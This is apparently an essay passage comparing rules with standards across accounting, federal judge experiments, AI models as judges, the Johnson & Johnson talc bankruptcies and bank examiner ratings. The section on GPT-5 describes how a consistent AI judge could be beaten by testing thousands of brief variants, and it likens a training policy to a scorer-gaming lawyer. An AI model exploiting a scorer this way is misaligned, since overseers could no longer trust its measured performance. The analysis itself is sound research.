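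In published accounts, discretion seems to help investors on average. *Principles-Based Standards and Earnings Attributes* (Folsom, Hribar and colleagues, 2016) measured how much each company's reporting relied on principles-based standards in a given year. Where reliance was greater, earnings were more informative, more persistent and more strongly associated with future cash flows. But managers used the added discretion to manage earnings when the company was close to bankruptcy, issuing shares or growing fast, or when profit was near a prominent benchmark, such as zero or last year's figure. Managers have the most to gain from flattering figures at these times, which are often also when investors most need accurate ones.

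Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, in *The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments*, found a similar link to earnings targets in a large sample of audits inspected by the US audit regulator. Managers more often had incentives to meet or beat a target when an adjustment proposed by the auditor went unrecorded, and those accounts contained more material misstatements. The study does not compare precise with imprecise standards, but it uses audit records instead of auditors' memories.

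Some archival evidence counts against discretion. Ahmed, Neel and Wang (as summarised by Lim and Cheng) compared companies in 20 countries that adopted the international standards in 2005 with companies in countries that did not. The adopters smoothed their profits more and were slower to report losses. Adopting the international standards changed much more than the precision of the rules, so the study is harder to interpret than the lease experiments.

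Enforcement may explain some of this disagreement. Schantl and Wagenhofer (2021), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, model an entrepreneur who must report whether a project's chance of success is above some threshold. Each project costs 1. A risky project pays 2 if it succeeds and a safer one pays 1.5, so the risky project is worth funding if its chance of success is above 50 percent and the safer one only above 67 percent. A rule with a single threshold of, say, 60 percent would reject some risky projects that are worth funding and accept some safer ones that are not.

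A standard can apply the right threshold to each project, but the enforcer then has to spend more to find out which kind of project it was, so a limited budget deters less misreporting. In the model, the rule is better when penalties are low and the standard when they are high. In between, the better choice depends on how much more the standard costs to enforce. Very high penalties can also do harm if investigators sometimes punish honest entrepreneurs by mistake. The same international standards could therefore work well in one country and badly in another.

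The penalties for a bad judgement may also be lighter than people fear, at least for auditors. Lim and Cheng report that Kadous and Mercer ran mock trials of auditors who had allowed aggressive accounting. Most juries found against the auditor when the accounting broke a precise standard, but for the auditor when the standard was imprecise. There is little comparable research on company executives. If juries treated executives the same way and executives learned this, they might lose some of the caution seen in the lease experiments.

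### Lehman Brothers looks for a lawyer

A precise rule can also lead a company to look for a friendly adjudicator. In the year before it collapsed in September 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers was under pressure to show that it was borrowing less. Banks routinely raise cash through repurchase agreements, or repos, in which they hand over bonds and promise to buy them back, often within days. Accountants normally treat a repo as a loan, so the bonds stay on the bank's balance sheet and the debt is added to it.

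Lehman used a version of the repo called Repo 105, in which it handed over at least $105 of bonds for every $100 of cash, compared with roughly $102 in an ordinary repo. The American accounting rule allowed a bank to record a sale if it had given up control of the bonds. Lehman reasoned that it had given up control because the $100 it received would not buy $105 of replacements. It took the bonds off its balance sheet and used the cash to pay other debts. A few days into the next quarter, it borrowed the money to buy the bonds back.

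At the end of May 2008, Lehman had removed about $50 billion of assets from its balance sheet in this way. This lowered its reported net leverage, roughly its assets divided by its shareholders' tangible capital, from 13.9 to 12.1. An ordinary repo would have raised the same cash more cheaply.

The rule also required the bonds to be out of reach of Lehman's creditors even if Lehman went bankrupt. Banks usually show this with a lawyer's opinion that the transfer is a true sale. Lehman could not find an American law firm that would write one, according to ABA Journal's *Lehman Used Linklaters Opinion to Justify Aggressive Accounting, Report Says*. It relied on one that Linklaters, a London firm, had written for Lehman's European arm. Lehman's American units then sent their bonds to London so that the European arm could carry out the transactions.

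The opinion was not obviously wrong. In the version in Linklaters' *Repurchase Transactions under a Global Master Repurchase Agreement* (2006), the argument is that someone who pledges an asset for a loan keeps a right to that very asset, but the standard repo contract entitled Lehman only to equivalent securities, so English law would regard the transfer as a sale. Linklaters limited the opinion to English law and examined only the standard contract. ABA Journal notes that there was no suggestion that the firm had acted in conflict with UK law.

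Lehman was gaming a rule. It had borrowed money that it had to repay, and it chose the size of the transfer and the lawyer's country so that its accounts would not show the debt. Forum shopping can therefore happen under a rule as well as a standard, whenever the rule contains a condition that somebody has to certify and the company can choose who certifies it. Some bankrupt companies can choose their court in the same way.

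A standard requiring accounts to reflect economic substance might have caught Repo 105, since Lehman's own financial controller thought the transactions had none. But an auditor would have had to enforce it against a client who could point to a precise test and a legal opinion. The auditors whom Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley surveyed had let through 39 of the 46 transactions that clients had structured to fit a precise standard.

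## Federal judges in experiments: whether a standard makes them easier to sway

Auditors depend on their clients for fees, which helps explain why clients sometimes win them over. Neither party pays a federal judge, so if a vague standard makes judges easier to sway, the standard itself is more likely to be the cause.

### A prosecutor who tells the truth

A party can sway a judge without lying, even when the law isn't vague. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a rational judge who knows that the prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Before the investigation, both put the chance of guilt at 30 percent. The judge considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50 percent. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, such as which witnesses to subpoena and which forensic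 tests to order, but he must report the full result honestly.

If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If he always uncovers the truth, she convicts the 30 percent of defendants who are guilty. He does best with an investigation that always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 innocent, so his reports incriminate 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones and clear the other 40. A judge who reads an incriminating report puts the chance of guilt at 30 in 60, which is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants, even though she knows that 70 percent are innocent.

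The prosecutor cannot do better than this. A rational judge's estimates of guilt after reading the report must average 0.3, her starting estimate, and she convicts only when her estimate is at least 0.5. So 0.5 × P(conviction) can be at most 0.3, and P(conviction) at most 0.6. If the starting probability is p and the judge's threshold is a higher number t, the limit is p/t.

The investigation does not make the judge's decisions more accurate. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right in 70 cases out of 100. With the reports, she correctly convicts 30 people and correctly acquits 40, so she is still right in 70.

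Honest reporting is a strong assumption, but American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that, even without this assumption, no other way of communicating with a rational judge would gain the prosecutor more. However, their model leaves out a defence lawyer who could order her own tests.

### What vagueness adds

The same arithmetic applies when the only question is whether a driver exceeded 55 miles per hour. Vagueness could even make the prosecutor's job harder, because his best investigation brings the judge exactly to her threshold, and he has to know where that is. If he aims for 50 percent and she requires 55 percent, she convicts nobody. Robertson finds something similar when he extends the model to a loss-averse judge, who minds a loss more than she values an equal gain. If the prosecutor underestimates her loss aversion,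 he cannot persuade her.

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be 50 or 75 percent. If the prosecutor aims for 50, he incriminates 60 defendants in 100, but only half the judges convict, which gives 30 convictions. If he aims for 75, he can incriminate only 40, but every judge convicts them. If he knew each judge's threshold, he would average 50 convictions. If the threshold were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, the chance of a conviction would equal the judge's estimate of guilt, which averages 30 percent whatever he investigates, so he would gain nothing by choosing his tests cleverly.

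A standard can create this kind of uncertainty, since a party does not know how much it will take to satisfy the judge. But it also lets the party argue about what counts as reasonable, and so try to change the threshold, and it gives the judge more room to decide as she likes. The prosecutor model excludes both possibilities because its judge has fixed preferences and a fixed question to answer.

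### Sixty-one judges and a car accident

Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, tested whether rules constrain judges more than standards do. They recruited 61 American federal judges and registered their plan before running the experiment. Each judge had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied in an invented case. A passenger was severely injured while her friend was driving, and a court valued her pain and suffering at $750,000. She would receive the full amount under Nebraska law, but Kansas law, as it then stood, capped such damages at $250,000.

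Some judges sat in Wyoming, where a rule requires them to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Others sat in South Dakota, where a standard tells them to work out which state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute and use that state's law. South Dakota's precedents pointed to the state where both parties lived. The accident always happened in one of the two states and the parties always lived in the other, so the rule and the standard led to opposite answers. The researchers also varied which party deserved more sympathy, for example by making someone a paramedic or a drug dealer. Every judge received a memorandum from each side and the full text of the authorities cited in it.

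Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, reprint the counts.

| Law the judge had to apply | Applied the cap when the law required it | Applied the cap when the law did not | Followed the law overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule (Wyoming) | 3 of 5 | 1 of 8 | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| Standard (South Dakota) | 6 of 23 | 9 of 25 | 22 of 48 (46%) |

Under the standard, judges were slightly less likely to apply the cap when the law called for it than when it did not. Judges seem to have followed the law much more closely under the rule, but Klerman and Spamann found "at best weak evidence" that rules constrain judges more than standards do. They were more confident in an earlier draft with the same title (Klerman and Spamann 2021), where they reported "stronger evidence" for this difference than for any effect of law at all.

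The caution makes sense because only 13 judges applied the rule. A regression in Posner and Saran's article estimates the gap between rule and standard at 32 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 62. Another test, comparing how strongly the law moved judges under each, gives p = 0.06. If the standard lowered the share of judges who followed the law from 70 to 50 percent, which would matter a great deal to litigants, an experiment with groups of 13 and 48 would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time.

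The rule and the standard differed in content as well as in form, a problem that more judges would not have solved. Some judges may find it natural to apply the law of the place where an accident happened, and they would look obedient in Wyoming and disobedient in South Dakota. Spamann and Klerman (2023), in *Law Matters Less Than We Thought*, report that judges under the standard did tend to decide by the place of the accident. Of the 48 judges, 26 did so.

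Scholars also disagree about whether those 26 were wrong. Klerman and Spamann argue that South Dakota's courts had turned the standard into something close to a rule about where the parties live, the same process that Cohen expects in tax treaties. Posner and Saran point out that the standard lists several other connections for a court to weigh, including the place of the injury, so a judge who chose the accident state may just have used the discretion it gave her.

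But 14 of the 26 judges used the wrong date. Rodgers moved away after the accident, and they reasoned from where he lived by the time of the lawsuit instead of where he lived on the day of the accident. That looks more like a slip under time pressure than a response to advocacy. A standard that requires judges to weigh more factors gives them more chances to get one wrong.

Some judges may also have disliked the cap, which would have cost a badly injured woman $500,000. Nineteen of the 61 applied it, but by the researchers' reading of the law, 28 should have. The shortfall was 17 percentage points under the standard and 8 under the rule. The two Wyoming judges who wrongly avoided the cap both invoked an exception for public policy. In South Dakota, 17 judges avoided it against the precedents, and none of them mentioned public policy. Perhaps a standard makes it easier for judges to avoid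 a law they dislike without saying so, and Posner and Saran suggest that it may have given them "cover". But two Wyoming judges are too few for a firm comparison, and 9 of the 17 had made the mistake about where Rodgers lived.

### Sympathetic defendants

Lawyers can try to sway a judge by stressing facts that make their client likeable. If standards make judges easier to sway, sympathy should matter more under a standard. In the accident case it did not. Under the standard, 7 of 24 judges applied the cap when the defendant was the more sympathetic party, and 8 of 24 did when the plaintiff was. Under the rule, the figures were 3 of 6 and 1 of 7. A sympathy effect would produce a difference in that direction, but with so few judges it could easily be chance. Across all 61 judges, the difference favored the sympathetic party by 4 percentage points, with a rough 95 percent interval from 19 points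 against that party to 28 points in its favor. Klerman and Spamann therefore found no sympathy effect, but they could not rule out a fairly large one.

An earlier experiment did find a large effect from legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. They varied these facts and a weak precedent. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges affirmed the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's character.

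With only about 16 judges for each defendant, the true difference could be much smaller than 45. The finding that precedent had no effect has held up better. In *Judges in the Lab* (2021), Spamann and several colleagues gave 299 judges in seven countries an international criminal appeal and again found no effect of precedent.

This kind of influence can be hard to detect from a judge's written reasons. A losing party or an appeal court sees only the opinion, and an opinion that cites only law may come from a judge who would have decided the other way for a different defendant. The influence showed up here only because the defendants' traits were randomly assigned.

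Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015), in *Heart Versus Head*, also studied whether judges favour litigants they feel for. In a summary for The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, they concluded that judging is not "law all the way down". Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017) later reviewed the wider research in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*. They found that judges sometimes rule more favourably for sympathetic litigants, but warned that scholars go looking for judicial failings and that nobody can estimate how many real cases come out differently as a result.

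The accident experiment compared a rule with a standard and found no sign that the standard let sympathy influence judges more. The war crimes experiment made no such comparison, so it cannot show that vagueness had this effect. Sympathy may matter more when the defendant is accused of war crimes than when two friends have had a car accident, whether the law is a rule or a standard.

Judges also differ from one another before anyone tries to sway them. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe a study of American asylum cases in which some judges granted asylum to a high percentage of applicants and others almost never did, even though the cases reached them at random. Deciding whether an applicant has a well-founded fear of persecution takes judgement, but that may not explain the variation, because federal criminal sentences also vary considerably from judge to judge under highly structured guidelines.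 In the notation of the first section, *j* matters a good deal under both. Klerman (2023), in *Bias in Choice of Law*, adds some evidence from real vehicle accident cases that state courts favour residents of their own state.

### An argument that helped only against a rule

Unlike these experiments, the one in *For the Sake of Argument* (Sheppard and Moshirnia, 2013) varied the argument itself. Law students and recent graduates acted as judges in a politically divisive case, under either a bright-line rule or a looser law, and only some of them received legal arguments.

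Argument had an effect only under the bright-line rule, where it made people less likely to follow the rule's straightforward meaning and more likely to reach the outcome they preferred. Sheppard and Moshirnia suggest that people used the arguments as a shortcut, because a lawyer had already justified the decision they wanted.

On this account, a judge applying a loose standard can reach the result she prefers without straining the wording, so an advocate adds little. An advocate helps more under a strict rule, because the judge needs a reason to depart from it. The tax practitioners in Cuccia's experiment did something similar when they satisfied a strict numerical threshold by reinterpreting the evidence. If this is right, a standard mostly makes room for the judge's own preferences, and a party gains more from finding a judge who already agrees with its position than from improving its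 brief.

Students may be a poor guide to how judges decide, however. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, ran the same experiment with 31 federal judges and 91 students from elite American law schools. Sympathy influenced the judges but the law did not, and the reverse was true of the students. Experienced judges may also be able to come up with their own excuses for departing from a rule, in which case a lawyer's argument would help them less than it helped the students.

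### The same case before GPT-5

Posner and Saran gave GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, the original materials from the accident case word for word, and ran each of the eight versions 25 times. GPT-5 followed the law in all 200 runs, under both the rule and the standard, while the judges did so in 52 percent of their decisions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's result, and neither model responded to sympathy. Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2025) had reported a similar pattern in the war crimes case with an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, which was strongly affected by precedent.

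These scores count the parties' home state as the only correct answer under the standard, which Posner and Saran doubt. If judges may properly weigh the connections differently, some of the gap between 52 and 100 percent comes from the model always choosing the conventional reading. Posner does not regard that consistency as a clear improvement. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a lecture in which he noted that law students are rigid in the same way and asked whether anyone would want them as judges.

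The less capable models are more informative about standards. GPT-4o followed the law in 90 percent of runs of the accident case, and all 21 of its mistakes came under the standard, in versions where it should have applied the cap. It mentioned the cap in seven of them. In six, it mentioned a Hawaiian case cited by the side with the weaker position, which none of the 17 judges who made the same choice mentioned. This may be a small sign that argument swayed the model where the law was vague, though GPT-4o could have chosen the outcome first and added the citation afterwards. GPT-4.1 always followed the standard and never followed the rule, apparently because it always preferred the law of the parties' home state. Testing it only under the standard would have shown no errors.

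Instructions also affect how language models weigh law against justice. Bar-Ilan University describes six experiments, covering about 50,000 decisions, that compared three language models with laypeople and legal professionals. The human participants balanced law and justice, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and tended to disregard the legal rules when told to decide by justice.

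GPT-5's consistency is good evidence that it can apply this standard to competent briefs from both sides, but not that a party trying to win couldn't sway it. Klerman and Spamann wrote both memoranda to give judges a realistic case, and nobody rewrote either to find out what would change the model's decision. The 200 runs also covered only eight versions of the file, many nearly identical. In the notation, Posner and Saran varied *x* and kept *m* almost constant, whereas a litigant picks the *m* that works best.

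Even a very low failure rate may not protect an AI judge from someone who can keep trying. Suppose one in 1,000 versions of a bad brief would win. A lawyer who files one version will almost certainly lose, but if she can test 3,000 on her own copy of the model, she has about a 95 percent chance of finding a winner. If the model is consistent, that brief will probably win again in court. She cannot do this with a human judge, who will not read 3,000 drafts and whose colleague might decide the case differently.

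Consistency therefore helps the persuader, just as a known threshold helps the prosecutor. A better test would keep the accident the same, let one side's lawyer revise a memorandum and retest it on the model without limit, and compare how often the wrong side won under the rule and under the standard. A policy in training is already in a similar position to that lawyer, because it gets thousands of attempts at the same scorer.

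## Bankruptcy courts and bank examiners: choosing who decides

A sympathetic judge may help a litigant more than a better brief, but most litigants have little control over who hears their case. A large American company filing for bankruptcy has more control, because it can file wherever it has its legal home, its headquarters or its main assets, and it can add to those options by setting up a new company almost anywhere.

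Between 2021 and 2025, the healthcare company Johnson & Johnson (J&J) tried three times to settle lawsuits over its talcum powder through the bankruptcy of a subsidiary. Each attempt depended on what a particular court meant by "good faith".

### Good faith in three regions

By October 2021, J&J faced about 38,000 lawsuits alleging that its talc products had caused ovarian cancer, and more than 400 alleging mesothelioma, a cancer associated with asbestos. J&J denies that its products contained asbestos or caused these diseases. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, summarized the litigation to that point in *In re LTL Management, LLC* (2023). The company had settled about 6,800 claims for just under $1 billion and often won at trial. But one Missouri jury had awarded 22 plaintiffs $4.69 billion, which an appeals court reduced to $2.24 billion, and thousands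 more lawsuits were likely over the following decades.

Bankruptcy offered a way to deal with all of these claims at once. A filing pauses lawsuits against the bankrupt company. In asbestos cases, the court can also send present and future claims to a trust if at least 75 percent of voting claimants accept the plan. J&J did not want to file for bankruptcy itself, so it planned to move the claims into a new subsidiary that would file instead.

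Opponents can ask a court to dismiss a bankruptcy that a company did not file in good faith. The bankruptcy statute neither requires good faith nor rules out such a requirement, as the Third Circuit acknowledges. Judges developed the requirement from their power to dismiss a case for "cause" and from the purposes of bankruptcy law. The federal courts of appeals have read it differently, and each court's reading binds the bankruptcy judges in its region.

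| Court of appeals | Where it governed J&J's cases | When a judge can dismiss for lack of good faith |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Circuit | North Carolina, 2021 | The reorganisation is objectively futile, and the company also filed in subjective bad faith |
| Third Circuit | New Jersey, 2021 to 2024 | The company is not in financial distress, whatever its motives |
| Fifth Circuit | Houston, 2024 to 2025 | The judge weighs the circumstances, with the company's finances as one factor |

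The Fourth Circuit's test suits a rich company best, because an opponent has to prove both parts, and futility is hard to prove against a company with plenty of money and a workable plan. The Third Circuit's test suits such a company worst, and the Fifth Circuit's leaves the most to the individual judge. In *'Good Faith' Bankruptcy Filings Get Fresh Look Ahead of J&J Move*, the bankruptcy lawyer Matthew Gensburg told Bloomberg Law that courts judge good faith in such cases by "gut feeling".

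### A company two days old

On October 12, 2021, the J&J subsidiary responsible for the powder used a Texas law that allows a company to divide itself in two and allocate its assets and debts between the halves. One new company received the business. The other, LTL Management, received the talc claims, about $6 million in cash, some royalties, and the right to draw as much as $61.5 billion from J&J and the sister company to pay claims. LTL became a North Carolina company and filed for bankruptcy there two days after the split, a manoeuvre lawyers call the Texas two-step.

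The venue rule lets a company file where it has had its legal home for the longer part of the previous 180 days. Two days in North Carolina were enough for a company that had barely existed. J&J gamed a precise rule, much as a company does when it shortens a lease to 74 percent of a machine's life. But the law backs this rule with a standard that lets a judge move a case for the convenience of the parties or "in the interest of justice".

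Judge Craig Whitley used it a month later. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Western District of North Carolina's *Order Transferring Case to the District of New Jersey* accepts that LTL had complied literally with the venue rule, but calls its conduct "manufacturing forum". Whitley thought LTL had probably picked his district because of the Fourth Circuit's test and an earlier ruling there on how to estimate asbestos claims. Four other companies had already used the two-step to file in the same district, all with the same law firm. LTL argued that this had given the court valuable experience, but Whitley replied that the court had it only because every such company had filed there.

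LTL accused the claimants of forum shopping too, since they wanted a court where the case would be easier to dismiss. Whitley said the forum shopping counted against both sides. Forum shopping is hard to stop because moving a case away from one side's preferred court often moves it towards the other's.

The transfer is only modest evidence that a vague standard can close a loophole in a precise rule, because Whitley gave more weight to New Jersey being a better place to run the case. J&J and LTL had their offices there, and about 35,000 of the lawsuits were already before a federal judge there at J&J's request. Claimants had also asked for a transfer in one of the four earlier cases, that of a company called Bestwall. Bestwall had a very similar history, but its headquarters were in Atlanta and its creditors were scattered, and another judge in the district kept the case.

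### Thirty billion dollars less

In New Jersey, Judge Michael Kaplan refused to dismiss LTL's case because he thought bankruptcy would pay claimants sooner and more fairly than jury trials. The Third Circuit reversed him in January 2023. It held that only a company in financial distress may use this kind of bankruptcy, and that LTL was not in distress. LTL could draw on $61.5 billion, and its own lawyer had said at the first hearing that $2 billion was more than it could reasonably owe.

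J&J's belief that bankruptcy was best for everyone did not help, "no matter how sincerely held". Under this reading, a company gains little by presenting its motives well, because the court looks at its finances. The Third Circuit had reduced the influence of *m*, in the notation of the first section, but it had also given J&J a figure to target.

Hours after the dismissal, LTL, which owed money to thousands of cancer patients, replaced its $61.5 billion agreement with one that rested mainly on a J&J holding company worth around $30 billion. It gave up the difference so that it would look poor enough for bankruptcy, then filed again in New Jersey. According to the Third Circuit's *In re LTL Management LLC* (2024), LTL's chief legal officer admitted that it had accepted less money to meet the court's objections to the first filing.

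LTL still did not look poor enough for bankruptcy. Its expert estimated that its talc liabilities would reach $21 billion in the worst case, if it fought every claim and lost. Kaplan found that the holding company would fetch $22.3 billion even in a forced sale, so he dismissed the second case. The Third Circuit upheld the dismissal in July 2024.

J&J might have succeeded by cutting the funding further to close the $1.3 billion gap, but the Third Circuit wanted meaningful evidence that insolvency was a realistic possibility, and a worst case from the company's own expert did not provide it. Claimants had also sued over the exchange of funding agreements, and a larger cut would have helped them argue that J&J was hiding money from its creditors. The court left that question to the claimants' lawsuit.

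### Houston

For the third bankruptcy attempt, LTL divided itself again. One of the new companies, Red River Talc, took the ovarian cancer claims and filed in Houston in September 2024, with a plan to pay $9 billion over 25 years. The American Bankruptcy Institute noted at the time that a Texas judge would not have to follow the Third Circuit's requirement that a debtor be in financial distress.

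Insurance Journal (2024) reports that J&J's lawyer acknowledged avoiding New Jersey to avoid the Third Circuit, and defended the choice by saying that the claimants had voted for the plan knowing the case would be in Texas. This argument has some force, because forum shopping is unfair mainly when one side does it to the other, and the company said that 83 percent of claimants had accepted the plan.

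The US Trustee, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog, asked Kaplan to bring the case back, but he left the decision to the Houston court, as Octus' *NJ Bankruptcy Court Says SDTX Should Decide Venue* reports. In October, Judge Christopher Lopez decided to keep this third case in Texas, applying the same "in the interest of justice" standard under which the first had been moved out of North Carolina. Octus' *Red River Talc Case to Stay in SDTX* gives his reasons, among them that Red River was a Texas company and that more of its claimants lived in Texas than in New Jersey. He thought that objections to the filing belonged in a motion to dismiss.

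J&J also got the reading of good faith it wanted. In March 2025, Lopez ruled that the Third Circuit's decision did not bind him and that a company's finances were only one factor in judging good faith. But he rejected the plan and dismissed the case for other reasons, which ABI summarises.

The vote was defective. At first only 70 percent of claimants accepted the plan, which needed 75 percent. The figure rose to 83 percent after one law firm changed the votes of its 11,000 clients from no to yes. Those clients, women with cancer, had two business days and a weekend to respond. Many other lawyers had voted on clients' behalf without authority. Lopez found that at least half of the more than 90,000 votes could not be counted, and wrote that the irregularities were "all done to get to 75% at any cost".

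The plan would also have protected hundreds of other parties, including retailers that had sold the powder, from lawsuits by claimants who had voted against it. In June 2024, the US Supreme Court had ruled in a case about Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, that a bankruptcy court generally cannot shield parties that are not bankrupt from lawsuits unless the claimants consent. Lopez held that an exception for some asbestos cases did not cover the retailers.

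Forum shopping helps only where courts disagree, so it could not avoid the 75 percent threshold or the Supreme Court's ruling, which applied in all three places. The Houston court seems to have been more lenient on good faith, however. ABI's *BMI Oldco, In re* records that in May 2025, a judge in the same district let another talc company's bankruptcy continue because a trust funded by its parent company served a valid purpose.

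J&J's strategy may have been a good bet even though it failed. After a dismissal, J&J could try again in another court. A company with an independent 30 percent chance of success in each of three courts would have a 66 percent chance of succeeding in at least one. (The chances would rarely be independent, since a bad plan is likely to fail everywhere.) J&J also benefited during the first case, which lasted about a year and a half, because the court's pause on talc lawsuits protected J&J and hundreds of other parties as well as LTL.

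After Lopez's ruling, J&J said it would not appeal, had no intention of settling and would release about $7 billion it had set aside (MT Newswires, *Johnson & Johnson Faces Setback as Bankruptcy Court Denies Talc Settlement Plan*, 2025). But it settled the following year without using bankruptcy. In July 2026, a federal judge cast doubt on about 69,000 claims (Claims Journal, *Judge Casts Doubt on 69,000 Cases Alleging J&J Talc Caused Cancer*, 2026). Within a week, J&J agreed to pay $5.5 billion to end the remaining ovarian cancer lawsuits (ABC News, *Johnson & Johnson proposes $5.5 billion talc settlement*, 2026). It expects to pay $3 billion of this in 2027, and the total could rise with the number of people who take part (Knauth, *J&J reaches sweeping talc deal that could end decade of litigation*, 2026).

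The new deal looks much cheaper than the $9 billion bankruptcy plan, but that plan would have spread its payments over 25 years and covered people who had not yet fallen ill.

### Courts that want cases

Klerman and Reilly (2016) argue in *Forum Selling* that some judges also want to attract more cases, whether for prestige, to benefit the local area or to win re-election. In an ordinary lawsuit the plaintiff chooses the court, so a judge who wants more lawsuits has to make the court attractive to plaintiffs. In bankruptcy, the indebted company and its lawyers usually choose the court. A review of the article in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, mentions Delaware's effort to attract bankruptcies with practices that favour debtors.

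Klerman and Reilly's main example is the Eastern District of Texas, which received more than a quarter of all American patent infringement suits in 2014. They argue that judges there attracted patent owners by bending procedure, including how the court assigned cases, what each side had to disclose and when a defendant could have the case moved. *Forum Selling Abroad* describes similar behaviour among German judges in patent and press cases, who seem to compete mostly by reading procedural rules in the plaintiff's favour. Appeal courts have more trouble correcting procedural decisions such as a ruling that a transfer would not serve the interest of justice, which rests heavily on the judge's discretion.

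Very few judges need to behave this way for it to matter. Suppose plaintiffs win half their cases in each of 99 courts and 70 percent in one other. The average win rate across courts is 50.2 percent. But if half of all plaintiffs file in the friendly court, the average across cases is 60 percent. Defendants would therefore face a large change that a survey of judges would barely detect.

Companies may prefer a court because it is quick or knows the subject, so a busy court has not necessarily bent the law. Some courts would rather have fewer cases. Whitley sent LTL to New Jersey partly because his district had two judges and already had five bankruptcies of this kind. Limiting the choice of court may be the most reliable remedy. In 2017, the US Supreme Court narrowed the places where a patent owner can sue, and the Eastern District's share of patent cases fell.

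Houston's bankruptcy court became one of the most popular for large cases after it began sending them to a panel of two judges in 2016. A company filing there had a good idea of who would hear its case. Knowing who will decide makes it more worthwhile to try to influence them, as it did for the Chinese civil servants.

David Jones, one of the two judges, resigned in October 2023 after acknowledging a relationship with a lawyer who lived with him and had been a partner at Jackson Walker, a Texas firm that often appeared in his court. He had not disclosed the relationship to the parties, so they could not object to the conflict. Because bankruptcy judges approve the fees of many lawyers who appear before them, his impartiality in some of his decisions was open to question.

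The resignation is limited evidence of capture, because it establishes that Jones had a serious conflict of interest but not that he decided any case differently because of it. Testing that would require comparing his rulings in cases involving Jackson Walker's clients with his rulings in cases involving similar companies that used other firms. The relationship also does not explain the Houston court's popularity, since most companies that filed there had never heard of it. J&J filed there almost a year after Jones left.

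### One bank, two examiners

The talc cases cannot show how much a party gains by choosing its decision-maker, because J&J also changed its plan, funding and corporate structure each time it changed courts. American bank supervision allows a better comparison.

Examiners visit each bank and rate it from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure) on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They use plenty of numbers, but they have to judge whether the management deserves a 2 or a 3. State-chartered banks have both state examiners and federal ones, who come from either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). State and federal examiners take turns, with an examination every 12 or 18 months.

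Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to measure how lenient the two groups are. The study, published in final form in 2014, covers state banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports that the main sample excluded banks rated 4 or 5, but that the results held when the researchers added them.

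State and federal examiners took turns rating the same banks, and neither the bank nor the examiner chose whose turn it was, so differences in their ratings don't reflect different sets of banks. A bank might get a worse rating from the FDIC because it had made bad loans since the state's last visit. But over thousands of examinations, banks should get into trouble about as often before a state visit as before a federal one. The rotation therefore holds *x* roughly constant and changes *j*.

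Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly offset this by upgrading banks more often. Both results would be expected if the two groups drew the line between ratings in different places, because a bank near the line would get a 3 from the federal examiner, a 2 from the state examiner, and then a 3 again. The difference in how often they downgraded banks therefore does not measure how much worse the federal ratings were.

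In an earlier version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues (2012) found that the banks themselves also reported more bad loans, higher capital ratios and lower profits under federal supervision. Deciding that a borrower is unlikely to repay takes judgement, and banks seem to have exercised it differently depending on which regulator would examine them. Some of the numbers an examiner relies on are therefore part of the bank's presentation, *m*, even though they look like facts about *x*.

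The federal examiners' toughness seems to have reflected real weaknesses in the banks. Where state examiners were more lenient towards a bank than federal examiners were, that bank was more likely to fall into severe distress later. Distress is an independent check on the ratings, but this evidence is less conclusive than the comparison of ratings. The rotation decided who examined a bank and when, but not which states were lenient, and examiners may disagree most about banks that are already fragile.

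### Was it capture?

The researchers changed their minds about why state examiners were more lenient. In 2012, they wrote that capture by the industry and the characteristics of supervisory staff could explain some of the differences between states. By 2013, they had found "no support for the corruption hypothesis", which includes the idea that examiners go easy on banks because they hope to work for one (the revolving door). If that idea were right, examiners should be more lenient where they have more to gain from moving to a bank.

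The later version explains the gap in other ways. State supervisors seem to care more about the local economy, and they have different budgets and staffing from federal agencies. In a recession, a state supervisor might hesitate to downgrade a bank if that would reduce its lending to local firms. A shortage of trained examiners could have a similar effect on ratings, even if supervisors had no sympathy for banks.

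Whether a supervisor's concern for the local economy counts as capture depends on the definition. It is not corruption, and voters may want it from their state government. But a local banker would probably make the same argument about lending, so the supervisor may have come to share the industry's views. The study is evidence against capture through self-interest, but it does not rule out capture through shared views.

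Agarwal and colleagues show that the same bank can get a different result when a different person applies the same criteria. Their study doesn't establish that vagueness caused the gap, because they had no precise rule to compare with the ratings. Examiners might differ under a precise rule too, as judges do in criminal sentencing.

### Changing charter

State and federal examiners take turns examining a state bank. The bank cannot choose whose turn it is, but it can apply to leave this system by becoming a national bank, whose main supervisor is a federal agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). A national bank can apply for a state charter to enter the system.

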